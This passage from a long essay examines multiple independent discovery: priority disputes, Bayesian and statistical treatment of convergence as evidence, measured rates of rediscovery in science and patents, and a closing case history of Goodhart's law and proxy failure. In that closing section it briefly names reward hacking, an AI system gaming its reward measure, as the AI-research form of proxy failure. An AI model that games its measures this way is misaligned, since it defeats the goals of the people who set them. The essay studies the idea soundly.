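Colding's case is unusually well documented. Kragh reports that he presented his friction experiments in 1843, a year after Mayer's first paper, when he knew of neither Mayer nor Joule. In 1850 he mentioned both in footnotes, but he cited Mayer's 1845 paper, which suggests that he still hadn't seen the 1842 one. His early papers cite many German and French works but none in English. Copenhagen's libraries did not hold the *Philosophical Magazine*, a leading British journal, and Colding first learned of Joule from a German journal. Scientists elsewhere would also have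 had trouble learning of Colding's work, since his 1843 paper stayed unpublished until 1856 and then appeared only in Danish.

Dated drafts are better evidence than recollections, because the people recalling a discovery often have a stake in who was first. When Darwin received Wallace's essay on natural selection in 1858, he could produce his own unpublished essay from 1844 and a copy of a letter from 1857. Merton noticed that when a biography declares its subject indifferent to priority, a priority claim usually appears a few pages later. One biographer described the surgeon William Halsted as indifferent to priority, then some twenty pages later printed a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by about six years.

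Accusations of borrowing need the same caution. Merton describes how the Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca accepted that several other writers had reached his theory of the ruling class independently, but refused to believe it of Vilfredo Pareto. Mosca complained that plagiarism is hard to establish in the social sciences, because a borrower can keep the concept and change the words. The psychiatrist J. L. Moreno likewise denied that Kurt Lewin had reached his ideas about groups independently, and pointed out that some of Lewin's students had attended Moreno's workshops. Their attendance shows that Lewin could have learned of Moreno's ideas through them, but doesn't prove that he did.

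In 2026 an AI tool became one of the suspected channels. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said the company had taken up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied seeing that work and said that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026).

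People who make the same discovery without any contact may still share a teacher, a tool or a book. Around 1980, Georgy Egorychev and Dmitry Falikman each proved a 1926 conjecture about permanents, which are sums of products taken from a table of numbers. Whitty notes that both used the same inequality from geometry, which had itself been discovered simultaneously in the 1930s. The historian John Hedley Brooke points out that Darwin and Wallace each remembered Thomas Malthus's essay on population at a critical moment, and that both came from Britain, where industrial competition was widespread.

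A shared source best explains why two people reached the same idea when it contains the idea itself. Malthus wrote that populations outgrow their food supply, which is part of the theory of natural selection but far from all of it, and thousands of people read him without arriving at the theory. His essay explains why Darwin and Wallace were thinking about the struggle to survive much better than it explains why both concluded that the struggle would produce new species.

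Kuhn's pioneers do poorly on these checks. *Kuhn Revisited*, a 2026 conference paper, extends his list from twelve people to twenty and concludes that nearly all of them had contact with some of the others or knew their relevant work. Mayer's papers were much better known than historians had thought. At least two of the pioneers, Mayer and Helmholtz, also shared a source, the German chemist Justus Liebig. His muddled criticism of the idea of a "vital force" in living things led both to think about how animals produce heat and do work.

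### What agreement is evidence for

If several people made a discovery independently, their agreement seems to deserve some weight. The philosopher William Wimsatt called a result robust when several independent methods lead to it. The standard example is the number of molecules in a given amount of gas. By 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin could list more than a dozen ways of estimating it, from the colour of the sky to radioactive decay, and they roughly agreed. Each method could be wrong, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all wrong in the same direction by the same amount.

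The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason to expect such agreement between minds. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the observation that only a small part of what happens in any one place affects distant events. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but we can predict nearly all of its effect on the rest of the room from its temperature, pressure and a few other quantities. Wentworth thinks most of the world can be summarised this way, and that very different minds, human or artificial, will therefore learn roughly the same summaries and use them as concepts.

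If Wentworth is right, people from different fields may arrive at concepts such as "goal" or "agent" because those are good summaries of how some systems behave. Researchers have found some evidence for the hypothesis in image-recognition networks, where similar detectors for edges and curves appear across different designs. But those networks often learned from the same collections of photographs. The hypothesis also concerns concepts rather than theories. Carnot and Joule had much the same concept of temperature but disagreed about what happens to heat in an engine.

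The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often people reach a framing when it fits the problem than when it doesn't. Call the chance that a given person reaches it *p* if it fits and *q* if it doesn't. The ratio *p*/*q* is the likelihood ratio, and when *n* independent people all reach the framing,

odds afterwards = odds before × (*p*/*q*)^*n*

Suppose *p* is 30 per cent and *q* is 10 per cent. Each independent arrival then triples the odds that the framing fits, so five multiply them by 243. Someone who started at 10 to 1 against would end at about 24 to 1 in favour.

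This assumes that only five people looked. Each person who looked but did not arrive at the framing multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9. If twenty people looked and five arrived, the combined ratio is about 5.6. If thirty looked, it is about 0.45, which makes the five arrivals mild evidence against the framing. For most historical cases, the number who looked is unknown.

Dependence between the finders weakens the evidence further. Survey statisticians have the same trouble when they interview several members of one household, who tend to give similar answers. If *n* people's answers have a correlation of ρ with one another, the average of their answers is only as precise as an average over this many strangers:

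*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Five people with a correlation of 0.1 count as about 3.6 independent people, and five with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7. At 0.5, the figure stays below two no matter how many people there are.

The formula applies to researchers only by analogy. It describes the precision of averages, and an idea that several people share is not an average. Nobody has measured ρ for people who work on the same problem, either. But the analogy gives a rough sense of how much weaker the evidence becomes. With 1.7 finders instead of five, the ratio in the example falls from 243 to about 6, and the person who started at 10 to 1 against the framing still thinks it is probably wrong.

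A direct calculation can be even less kind. Suppose that there is a 1 per cent chance that all five took the framing from a textbook, which would have contained it whether or not it fits. The chance that all five agree is then about 1.24 per cent if the framing fits and 1.00 per cent if it doesn't, a ratio of only 1.24. Five independent arrivals are so unlikely that even an improbable textbook becomes the better explanation. (If the textbook's author had reached the framing by independent work, the five readers would count as roughly one person.)

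### When people agree on a mistake

Merton wrote that multiples confirm the truth of a discovery, then added in brackets that people have sometimes arrived at errors independently. This is the main objection to treating agreement as evidence, and it deserves more than a parenthetical remark. If a wrong framing comes to mind as easily as a right one, *p* and *q* are equal, the ratio is 1, and even a thousand independent finders would be no evidence that the framing is right. If the wrong framing comes to mind more easily, each new finder makes it *less* likely that the framing fits.

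For example, Lynch and Coulter retell how Watson and Crick, before they found the structure of DNA, built a three-stranded model and were convinced it was correct until Rosalind Franklin saw it and immediately found gross mistakes. Linus Pauling, in California, published his own three-stranded model in early 1953, and he too had put the strands' backbones on the inside. Neither side had copied the other's model, though Watson and Crick had learned model building from Pauling's earlier work.

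People with very different backgrounds can still make the same mistake, because everyday experience is a source nearly everybody shares. People who have never studied physics commonly expect a moving object to stop unless something keeps pushing it, because everything they have pushed has stopped once they let go. A philosopher in ancient Greece and a schoolchild today can hold this same mistaken belief without any contact between them.

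Wimsatt was aware of the danger. In the 1970s many mathematical models seemed to show that natural selection hardly ever favours traits that help a group at the expense of its members. The biologist Michael Wade then showed that the models shared simplifying assumptions that made this result likely. Although different people had built the models, these shared assumptions made them close to a single model.

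So people may converge on an idea because it is easy to think of rather than because it is true. I think their agreement is still some evidence, but this changes which agreements we should find convincing.

Agreement on a first thought is weak evidence that the thought is right, which is a reason for caution about ideas that newcomers to alignment share. Agreement on a specific result that takes long work to reach is stronger evidence, because two people are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. Seki and Bernoulli, for example, each calculated the Bernoulli numbers. It also matters whether the people who found an idea kept it after testing it. Watson and Crick dropped their three-stranded model of DNA after Franklin visited and criticized it.

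### Four questions to ask of any case

Colding and Joule show how the checks work on a single pair.

1. **Did they make the same claim?** Both held that work done against friction produces heat in strict proportion. Their measurements differed: Joule's figure from 1845 comes to about 4.8 joules per calorie and Colding's from 1847 to 3.7, on either side of the modern 4.2. If the claim is that physical energy is conserved, the match fails, because Colding thought that the mind uses it up.
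2. **Did the claim have the same role in their work?** Only partly. Joule wanted to know how much work a given amount of heat is worth, and the proportion was the answer. Colding was already sure that forces cannot perish, and did the experiments because his teacher, the physicist Hans Christian Ørsted, had told him that speculation was not enough.
3. **Was there a channel between them?** In 1843 there was apparently none, to judge from the dates, the footnotes and the Copenhagen libraries.
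4. **Did they have a shared source?** Both believed that God had made a universe in which nothing is ever lost. That belief could have led each of them to expect a conservation law, but neither could have got the proportion between work and heat from it without an experiment.

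## How often discoveries are made more than once in science and patents

Historians have collected many cases like Colding and Joule's. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) listed 148 multiples. Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264. Simonton found 1,434 in what Li and colleagues describe as a decade of manual searching.

These numbers are not rates, because the lists don't count all the discoveries made over the same period, including those with a single finder. Merton's 264 cases would be about 26 per cent of all discoveries if the total were a thousand, but less than 0.03 per cent if it were a million. Dividing Simonton's 1,434 multiples by the 12,761 major contributions he tabulated elsewhere gives 11 per cent, which is not a valid rate because he did not draw the multiples from that table. The multiples also run to 1990, while the table stops at 1900.

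The lists also depend on which cases historians noticed. Merton found that 92 per cent of the 36 multiples from before 1700 had led to a fight over priority, compared with 33 per cent of those from the first half of the twentieth century. He suggested that scientists were coming to expect others to make the same discovery. Another possibility is that early multiples left little trace unless somebody fought over them.

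*Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay on the history of technology, reports that Simonton's cases become more frequent over the centuries and that the gaps between the first finder and the last get shorter. The total number of discoveries has grown too, so the rise in frequency doesn't show that a given discovery has become more likely to have a second finder.

### Starting from a whole population

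To measure how often discoveries are made more than once, researchers have to start with a population of projects, papers or patents and look for repeats in it. Clancy collects five such attempts, by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, by Hill and Stein, by Painter and colleagues, by Bikard, and by Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds.

| Researchers | Population | What counts as a repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
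| Hagstrom | 1,947 academic scientists, surveyed in spring 1966 | Somebody else has already published the respondent's current project | 1.2% of current projects |
| Hill and Stein | Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams work independently on closely related proteins | 2.9% of proteins |
| Painter and colleagues | 3,488 new technical words in evolutionary medicine, from 2007 | More than one paper introduces the word in the same year | 5.6% of words |
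| Bikard | 29.3 million biomedical papers | Later authors often cite the two papers side by side | 10,927 pairs, or 0.04% of the number of papers |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | 6.3 million US patents with applications from about 1996 to 2012 | The patent office has to decide who invented first | 1,329 decisions, or 0.02% of patents |

The better-known figure from Hagstrom's survey is that over 60 per cent of the scientists said someone else had published a discovery of theirs first at least once in their careers. Clancy gives 63 per cent for at least once and 16 per cent for more than once. *Progression of the Inevitable* gives a smaller sample of 1,718, with 46 per cent for "once or twice" and 16 per cent for three or more times. The two accounts can't both be right about the 16 per cent. The abstract of Hagstrom's article, *Competition in Science* (1974), gives only "more than sixty per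 cent", which fits either. Another sociologist, Jerry Gaston, got a similar total from 203 British high-energy physicists, of whom 38 per cent had been beaten to publication once and 26 per cent more than once.

The career figure is so much higher because a career contains many projects. Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through a project, and so doubles 1.2 per cent to about 2.5 per cent for a whole project. At that rate, a scientist's chance of having lost at least one project to a rival is 22 per cent after ten projects and 64 per cent after forty. So if most of Hagstrom's respondents had completed far fewer than forty projects, either the rate per project was higher than 2.5 per cent or some of them remembered loosely similar work as a lost race.

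The figure of 2.5 per cent may be too low, since scientists who had abandoned a project because a rival published first would no longer have called it current. The estimate also rests on only about 23 people (1.2 per cent of 1,947). *Competition in Science* reports that about a third of the scientists worried that a rival would publish first on their current work, so the fear was far more common than the event.

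The protein data are the most reliable of the five. Biologists confidentially submit almost every finished model to the protein databank, so Hill and Stein had close to a census and could identify pairs of teams that had done the same work before either could read the other's paper. Their rate is also comparable with Hagstrom's. If two teams work on 2.9 per cent of proteins and one team works on each of the others, about 2.8 per cent of teams come second. The databank doesn't record how many teams gave up before they had a model to submit. The rate also depends on how similar two proteins must be to count as a match. Li and colleagues, who use 880 multiples from the same databank, give the threshold as a similarity score above 50 per cent, and a higher threshold would produce fewer matches.

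Painter and colleagues compiled a dictionary of the technical words used in evolutionary medicine up to 2006, then looked for new ones. They kept the new words that papers continued to mention in later years. A new word usually meant that somebody had borrowed an idea from another field. Of the 3,488 words, 197 (5.6 per cent) were introduced more than once in the same year. Some of these repeats come from one author using the same word in two papers, and Clancy guesses that the true rate is nearer 2 or 3 per cent. Words are also an imperfect guide to ideas, because two authors may pick up a word at the same conference rather than independently, and others may have the same idea but give it different names.

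Bikard's method finds pairs of papers that later authors treated as one discovery. Each paper needed at least five citations, and at least three later papers with accessible full text had to cite the two together. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, Bikard writes that some pairs are more alike than others, as with human twins. The paired papers often appeared back to back in the same journal issue, which is one way for editors to share credit. The method works well for finding recognised multiples, but it can't find pairs in which one paper went unread.

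Bikard's count is also hard to turn into a rate, because nobody knows how many of the 29.3 million papers could have met the conditions. Clancy argues that the rate must be well below 3 per cent if at least one paper in a hundred could have met them, but one in a hundred would give 3.7 per cent. The rate falls below 3 per cent only if more than about one paper in eighty was eligible. If one in ten was eligible, the rate is 0.4 per cent.

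The patent figure of 0.02 per cent is based on proceedings called interferences. Until 2013 the United States, unusually, gave a patent to the first person to make an invention, not the first to apply, and the patent office held an interference when two applicants claimed substantially the same thing. Clancy counts every interference decision as a repeat, although the office ruled in 3.5 per cent of them that the claims did not conflict, and some parties settled or withdrew. The figure therefore overstates how often interferences involved matching inventions, but it probably far understates how often two people invent the same thing, because an inventor who knew that a rival had made the invention first had little reason to spend money on a dispute.

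*Progression of the Inevitable* uses patent disputes to argue that simultaneous invention is normal. It cites work by the economist Adam Jaffe on near-simultaneous priority disputes. In 45 per cent of these cases, both parties could prove that they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70 per cent, within a year. Because these figures cover only disputes, they show that inventors who fought over priority often had working models at nearly the same time, but not how many inventions had a second inventor at all.

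Clancy also estimates the share of patented inventions that someone reinvents within ten years, which would include delayed rediscoveries. Cotropia and Schwartz studied 1.4 million US patents from 1999 to 2007. Examiners later cited about 14 per cent of them when rejecting a new application as unoriginal. Many of those rejections were minor, since applicants often begin with a broad claim and narrow it when an examiner objects. Frakes and Wasserman studied another set of 1.4 million applications. Examiners objected to 56 per cent of these at some point for lack of novelty, but only 32 per cent of all the applications failed. Even if lack of novelty caused every failure, at most 57 per cent of the novelty objections (32 divided by 56) led to failure. Multiplying 14 per cent by 0.57 gives an estimate that 8 per cent of patented inventions are reinvented within ten years.

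That 8 per cent is an upper bound on the share of patents that blocked a later application, and Clancy hesitates to rely on it heavily. It leaves out everyone who searched the records, found the earlier patent and stopped. It also includes people who knew of the earlier patent, copied it and failed to disguise the copying.

The rates of 2 to 3 per cent are far below the rate implied by Merton's list. The Poisson model fitted to that list gave an average of 0.85 finders per idea, which means about 37 per cent of discoveries should be multiples. A rate of 2.9 per cent implies an average of only about 0.06 finders. The gap most likely arises because historians listed famous discoveries that many people were pursuing, while Hill and Stein counted ordinary ones. The modern studies also stop counting soon after the first publication, so they would miss a rediscovery like De Vries's, which came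 35 years after Mendel's work.

### The chance that somebody else finds a missed idea

Merton's claim was about what would happen if the first finder had never published, whereas simultaneous discoveries show only what rivals were doing at the time. Clancy connects the two by treating the risk of losing a race as the yearly chance that somebody else publishes the idea. If that chance is 2 to 3 per cent, the chance that the idea remains unpublished after twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97^20 to 0.98^20).

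These estimates assume that a project takes a year. If it takes two, the same risk that someone else publishes first is spread over twice the time, and the chance that nobody publishes the idea within twenty years rises to between 74 and 82 per cent. The patent estimate of 8 per cent per decade, or about 0.8 per cent a year, implies that 85 per cent of inventions would have no second inventor after twenty years.

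The results change a great deal if the yearly chance is not constant. If it stays at 2 per cent, the chance that nobody publishes the idea in twenty years is about 67 per cent. If it starts at 2 per cent and grows by a tenth each year, that figure falls to about 30 per cent, and if it shrinks by a tenth each year, the figure rises to about 84 per cent. The surveys and databanks don't show which of these is right, because they record only what happens within a year or two of a discovery.

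An average rate also does not show how much ideas differ. If one idea in ten has a 10 per cent chance of being found each year and the rest have a 1.7 per cent chance, the average is about 2.5 per cent. After twenty years, somebody will have found about 88 per cent of the first group and 29 per cent of the rest.

There is good evidence that important ideas have more discoverers. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the rest. That comparison alone could be misleading, since two papers on the same protein may draw attention to each other. But more teams also chose proteins with high predicted citations, and a second paper cannot explain that, because Hill and Stein based the predictions on what biologists knew before anyone began work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans.

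Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. Among the scientists Hagstrom studied, the most cited were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery, even compared with colleagues who had published as many papers. When examiners rejected a patent application because of an earlier patent, the earlier patent tended to be a valuable one, whose owner kept paying the renewal fees or went to court over it. Simonton measured scientists' prominence by the length of their encyclopedia entries and found that the most prominent took part in the most multiples. Lord Kelvin took part in 30. But historians read the notebooks and letters of famous scientists much more closely than anyone else's, so they are more likely to notice a famous scientist's multiples.

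Crowding probably also differs between fields. The entrepreneur Jay Walker set up a company where teams think up inventions to patent. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Walker guesses that other people have already had nearly all of the company's ideas for e-commerce tools, but that earlier work or other inventors block only about a third of its ideas for games.

These differences make 2 to 3 per cent a poor benchmark for alignment. A list of rediscovered alignment ideas will mostly contain ideas people consider important. Its rate could be several times higher even if alignment is not unusual, because important ideas in structural biology are also found by more people.

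### When communities lose touch

The US patent office used to keep applications private until it granted the patent, which could take years. It then began to publish them 18 months after filing. Lück and colleagues compared applicants from just before and just after the change, and found that earlier disclosure reduced the number of applications that conflicted with a pending one by only 5 to 15 per cent. This suggests that not having heard about one another's work isn't the main reason researchers repeat it.

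Communication may matter more than this suggests, because inventors often don't read what the patent office publishes. *Progression of the Inevitable* describes a survey in which a third of inventors said they had not known of earlier claims while developing their own invention. A third had not heard of the inventions cited in their own patents until the survey. (A lawyer or examiner can add those citations.) The 5 to 15 per cent measures the effect of making the information available, and the effect would presumably be larger if everyone read it.

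The First World War interrupted communication much more severely, and the two sides' papers grew less alike each year it lasted. To measure this, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger translated the papers' titles into English, reduced the words to their stems and used a statistical method to identify topics. They compared each paper with the five most similar titles from each side. According to Clancy, before 1914 an American paper was about as similar to the closest work from Germany and its allies as to the closest American work. After the war, journals circulated between the two sides again and their papers stopped growing less alike, but they did not become as similar as they had been before. Relations remained unfriendly, and scientists from the two sides rarely met at conferences.

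The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for decades. Borjas and Doran describe how the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov built a school at Moscow State University, where the young Vladimir Arnold solved a famous problem and opened a new area of geometry. American mathematicians did much less work in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. After the barriers fell, Persi Diaconis of Harvard took a problem that had been a puzzle for twenty years to a Soviet colleague. He had already asked everyone in America who might know the answer, and it turned out that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

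We can compare this with what the measured rates predict. Suppose two communities have no contact for forty years. One produces ideas steadily, and the other has a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year of finding any given one of those ideas. After the forty years, the second community would still not know about 60 to 70 per cent of the first one's ideas.

Clancy doubts that the real gap was so large. American mathematicians cited many more Soviet papers after the isolation ended, but their total output and the citations to it changed little. The most important Soviet results may already have reached America, or Americans may have found them independently. Clancy suggests checking how many of the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that never left the country have an American counterpart. This would give a rate of rediscovery for important ideas with a known denominator, which none of the historical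 lists can provide.

The 2011 blog post *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* also lists several pairs of mathematicians who proved the same thing while separated by language, culture or the Cold War. For instance, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently found in the early 1970s that a fast method for any one of a large class of puzzles would solve them all. But these examples have the same weakness as Merton's list, because nobody has counted the theorems that only one side proved.

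The best example of scientists repeating a discovery in isolation is a formula from the Second World War. The physicist and historian Spencer Weart studied how nuclear scientists learned to calculate whether a chain reaction would sustain itself. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, six teams reached what is now called the four-factor formula without seeing one another's work. Three were in the United States, and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union. A Japanese team came close. This is one of the few historical cases where we know even roughly how many tried, and nearly all of them succeeded.

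The six teams used different notation for the formula, emphasised different factors and made different assumptions. Four mostly ignored it as a piece of theory, and only two used it in their experiments. By Patinkin's standard, that an idea must be central to the work, at most two of the six would count as discoveries.

The nuclear teams were also less independent than the wartime secrecy suggests, because physicists had published openly about fission in 1939, before the secrecy began. The teams had a shared source and an urgent common goal, and poor communication should produce the most repetition under those conditions. Scientists in the First World War also had shared sources, but most of them could choose new problems once they lost touch with each other.

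### Do breakthroughs come in multiples?

Li and colleagues tried to get beyond hand-made lists by using citation data on more than 40 million journal articles. They relied on the disruption index, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it builds on. Let *i* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only its references. The index is then

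D = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

If 80 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 100 cite only the references, the paper scores (80 − 20)/200, or 0.3. Scores range from −1, when every later paper cites both, to 1, when every later paper cites the paper but none of its references.

A paper's most-cited reference typically receives about 40 per cent of all citations to its references, so a high score depends largely on drawing readers away from that one work. Li and colleagues therefore take a high score as a sign that the new paper has displaced its most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. They selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and treated those that shared a most-cited reference as a multiple. They also used a language model to identify breakthroughs, and report 624 multiples.

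Some of these multiples had many more independent discoverers than a Poisson distribution would predict. The same long tail appeared in Merton's list, Simonton's list and the protein data. Li and colleagues conclude that Merton was wrong about the mathematics but right that breakthroughs are inevitable.

The long tail does not show that discoveries are inevitable. We would expect one if researchers crowd onto a few problems, in which case many other ideas may never be found. Evidence for inevitability would have to include the share of breakthroughs with only one finder, which the main text of the article doesn't give. If all 624 multiples came from the 12,564 papers and had two papers each, they would account for about 10 per cent of those papers. The long tail means the true share would be higher, but there is no reason to assume it is close to 100 per cent.

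Two papers that displace the same reference also may not contain the same discovery. The method works well for Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, whose papers both displaced a 1931 paper by Kurt Gödel and both showed that no mechanical procedure can settle every question in formal logic. But the article also uses the example of Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper, which displaced Lord Rayleigh's 1916 paper on convection currents. Lorenz found that a few simple equations for a moving fluid can behave unpredictably, a result that became a foundation of chaos theory. If someone else's paper had displaced Rayleigh's with a better theory of convection, the method would count that person as Lorenz's co-discoverer.

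To show that the problems match, Li and colleagues report that high-scoring papers share a field label with their most-cited reference 62 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for random pairs. But there are only 292 labels, and each, such as "Molecular Biology", covers thousands of unrelated discoveries. The test also compares each paper with the older work rather than with the other papers in its multiple, which are the ones supposed to match.

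The papers in a multiple may not be independent, since by design they all share a reference, and a later one may have drawn on an earlier one. The caption to the article's main figure states that multiple discoveries "are not independent". If that means one discoverer influenced another, the cases are not multiples in Merton's sense.

*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that the disruption index can also hide genuine multiples. Suppose that two papers announce the same discovery, and that every later author cites both of them and nothing older. Each paper scores 1. But if one paper cites the other, perhaps in a note added just before publication, then every later author cites the citing paper together with one of its references. The citing paper's score drops to −1, which excludes it from a sample that requires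 a score above 0.2.

Kim and colleagues developed an alternative to the disruption index. Their measure uses the whole citation network to represent what each paper builds on and what later work builds on it, then calculates how far apart the two representations are. Among landmark papers, the ten on which this measure and the disruption index disagreed most all belonged either to a simultaneous discovery or to a discovery that its authors had split between two publications.

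In a statistical model that included the new measure, the disruption index and the number of citations, a rise of ten percentile points on the new measure was associated with 34 per cent higher odds that a paper had won its authors a Nobel Prize. The disruption index had no significant association with the prize. The new method can also search for "twins", papers that later work builds on in the most similar way. But it treats two rival teams much like one team that published twice, so somebody still has to check who wrote each paper and what they had read.

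## Case history: measures that fail when they become targets

In 1902 the French administration of Hanoi, afraid of plague, offered residents one cent for every rat's tail. Residents brought in thousands. Then people began to see live rats without tails, perhaps because catchers had let them go to breed, and some residents started rat farms. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their stock and the rat population surged. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) uses the story to introduce proxy failure, in which a measure loses its link to its goal once somebody optimizes the measure.

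They find versions of the idea in economics, education, management, war, biology and AI, where researchers call it reward hacking, and they write that people have "discovered and rediscovered" it. The idea may be an unusually good example of a natural framing, depending on how many of these fields found it independently and whether they all found the same thing.

### Picking the luckiest and rewarding the coached

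Suppose an employer wants able workers but can see only a test score, which equals ability plus a random error. Ability is 40, 50 or 60, the error is −10, 0 or +10, and all nine combinations are equally common. The employer hires everyone who scores at least 60. Three combinations qualify: an ability of 50 with an error of +10, and an ability of 60 with an error of 0 or +10.

The hires have an average score of 63.3 and an average ability of 56.7. Errors average zero among the applicants but +6.7 among the hires, because good luck is one way to get a high score. Although nobody cheated, the test is also worse at telling the hires apart, and the correlation between score and ability falls from 0.71 among applicants to 0.5 among hires.

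Statisticians call this regression towards the mean, which Galton described in the 1880s using the heights of parents and their children. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the modern example that tall people are better at basketball, but the best players are unlikely to be the tallest.

Stricter selection widens the gap between score and ability. If ability and error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the top scorer among ten applicants averages about 72 in score and 61 in ability. For the top scorer among a thousand, the figures are about 96 and 73. The score overstates ability by 23 points instead of 11, but ability has risen too, so in this model the employer still gains from testing more people.

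Now suppose that a coaching course adds 20 points to an applicant's score without improving ability, and that only the applicants with an ability of 40 take it. Two of their three combinations now reach 60. The five combinations that qualify have an average ability of 50, the same as the applicants overall, so the employer could do as well by choosing at random. Across all nine combinations, the correlation between score and ability is zero.

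Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide such failures into four types. The lucky errors are the "regressional" type. In the "extremal" type, optimization reaches values so unusual that the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In the "causal" type, someone raises the measure without advancing the goal. In the "adversarial" type, people with their own aims exploit the measure, as the coached applicants did. John and colleagues call the first two types problems of inference and the last two problems of control, and add that an inference error becomes a control problem once somebody acts on it.

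Nearly all the earlier writers had control in mind. Ridgway, Campbell, Kerr, Holmström and Milgrom wrote about people who change their behavior because of a measure. Goodhart and Lucas wrote about statistical relationships that break down because people have changed their behavior. Those who wrote about pure selection were mostly statisticians.

### Management and the employment office

Merton was himself an early contributor. In a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, he described how officials come to treat rules as ends in themselves, which he called the displacement of goals. This is related to proxy failure but differs from it, because an official who follows a rule too faithfully isn't trying to raise a score.

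The management scholar V. F. Ridgway came much closer in *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956). One of Ridgway's main examples came from the sociologist Peter Blau, who had studied a public employment agency. When managers judged staff by the number of interviews they held, the staff held many interviews and put less effort into finding people jobs. Ridgway also argued that using several measures, or combining them into one score, doesn't solve the problem, because each arrangement creates its own distortions.

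Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) became a management classic. Kerr pointed out, for example, that universities hope for good teaching but promote people for research. This differs from Ridgway's complaint because nobody had thought that publications measured teaching, so no measure lost its link to a goal. John and colleagues would call this an open failure, in which the proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to optimization. In a closed failure, optimization itself makes the proxy worse. Their example is Lincoln Electric, which paid typists for each keystroke until, apparently, typists spent their lunch hours tapping the same key.

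The psychologist Donald Campbell, who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, stated as a law that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the social process it is supposed to monitor. For instance, test scores are a useful sign of what pupils know under normal teaching, but when they become the goal of teaching, they stop showing this and damage the teaching as well.

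Campbell also used the employment agency Blau studied as an example. He and Ridgway therefore do not count as independent discoverers, because their shared source already contained the idea itself.

### Campbell, Goodhart and Lucas

In July 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, gave a paper on British monetary policy at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference. The Bank of England had relied on a stable relationship between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy, but that relationship had broken down. Goodhart proposed in passing a law that a statistical pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

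Jeff Rodamar concluded in *There ought to be a law! Campbell versus Goodhart* (2018) that Campbell came first. According to a set of personal notes, *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently because postwar technocratic governance created the conditions*, Campbell hinted at the law from around 1969 and presented it at conferences in May and October 1974, which put him about fourteen months ahead of Goodhart. The philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz had described something similar in a 1971 book, though not as a law about measures.

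The four questions used earlier for Colding and Joule give a fairly clear answer for Campbell and Goodhart.

1. **Did they make the same claim?** Only in part. Both held that using an indicator for control makes it less informative. Campbell also claimed that the process behind the indicator gets worse, and Goodhart's sentence contains nothing about that. Manheim describes Campbell's topic as people exploiting a metric and Goodhart's as a breakdown in inference when the rules change.
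2. **Did the claim have the same role in their work?** No. It was a main worry in Campbell's work on evaluation and a wry aside in Goodhart's paper. On Patinkin's central-message test, Goodhart would not count as a discoverer of Goodhart's law.
3. **Was there a channel between them?** None is known. They worked in different disciplines on different sides of the Atlantic, and Manheim treats the two discoveries as independent. Fourteen months is long enough for news of a talk to travel, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.
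4. **Did they have a shared source?** Possibly a broad one. The notes on their convergence suggest that by the 1970s governments had spent decades managing by numbers, and the failures had become visible, from body counts in Vietnam to Soviet planning. That would explain why both men were thinking about indicators, but it doesn't supply the law.

Campbell and Goodhart therefore made a real simultaneous discovery, if we judge by the claim they have in common. Their ideas look more alike today than they did in 1975 because few people now quote Goodhart's own sentence. The usual version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. She took the name "Goodhart's law" from a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin. Strathern and Hoskin applied Goodhart's remark about money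 to examinations, which Campbell had already discussed.

The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about the models that governments use to predict the effects of policy. These models summarise how people behaved under past policies, but people base their decisions on what they expect the government to do. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes his conclusion that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". For example, unemployment used to fall when inflation rose. If a government raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, workers and firms may come to expect it, and the jobs may not appear.

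Manheim calls Goodhart's remark a precursor of the Lucas critique. Goodhart's remark was published before Lucas's paper, which came out in 1976, but the paper had circulated since 1973, before both Goodhart's conference and Campbell's talks. Goodhart and Lucas made nearly the same claim, that a regularity breaks down when policymakers rely on it. Both were monetary economists watching the same relationships fail in the same years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than Goodhart's agreement with Campbell.

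The Lucas critique is less similar to Campbell's law. Workers change their plans in response to the inflation rate, but nobody pays them according to it and they don't try to raise it.

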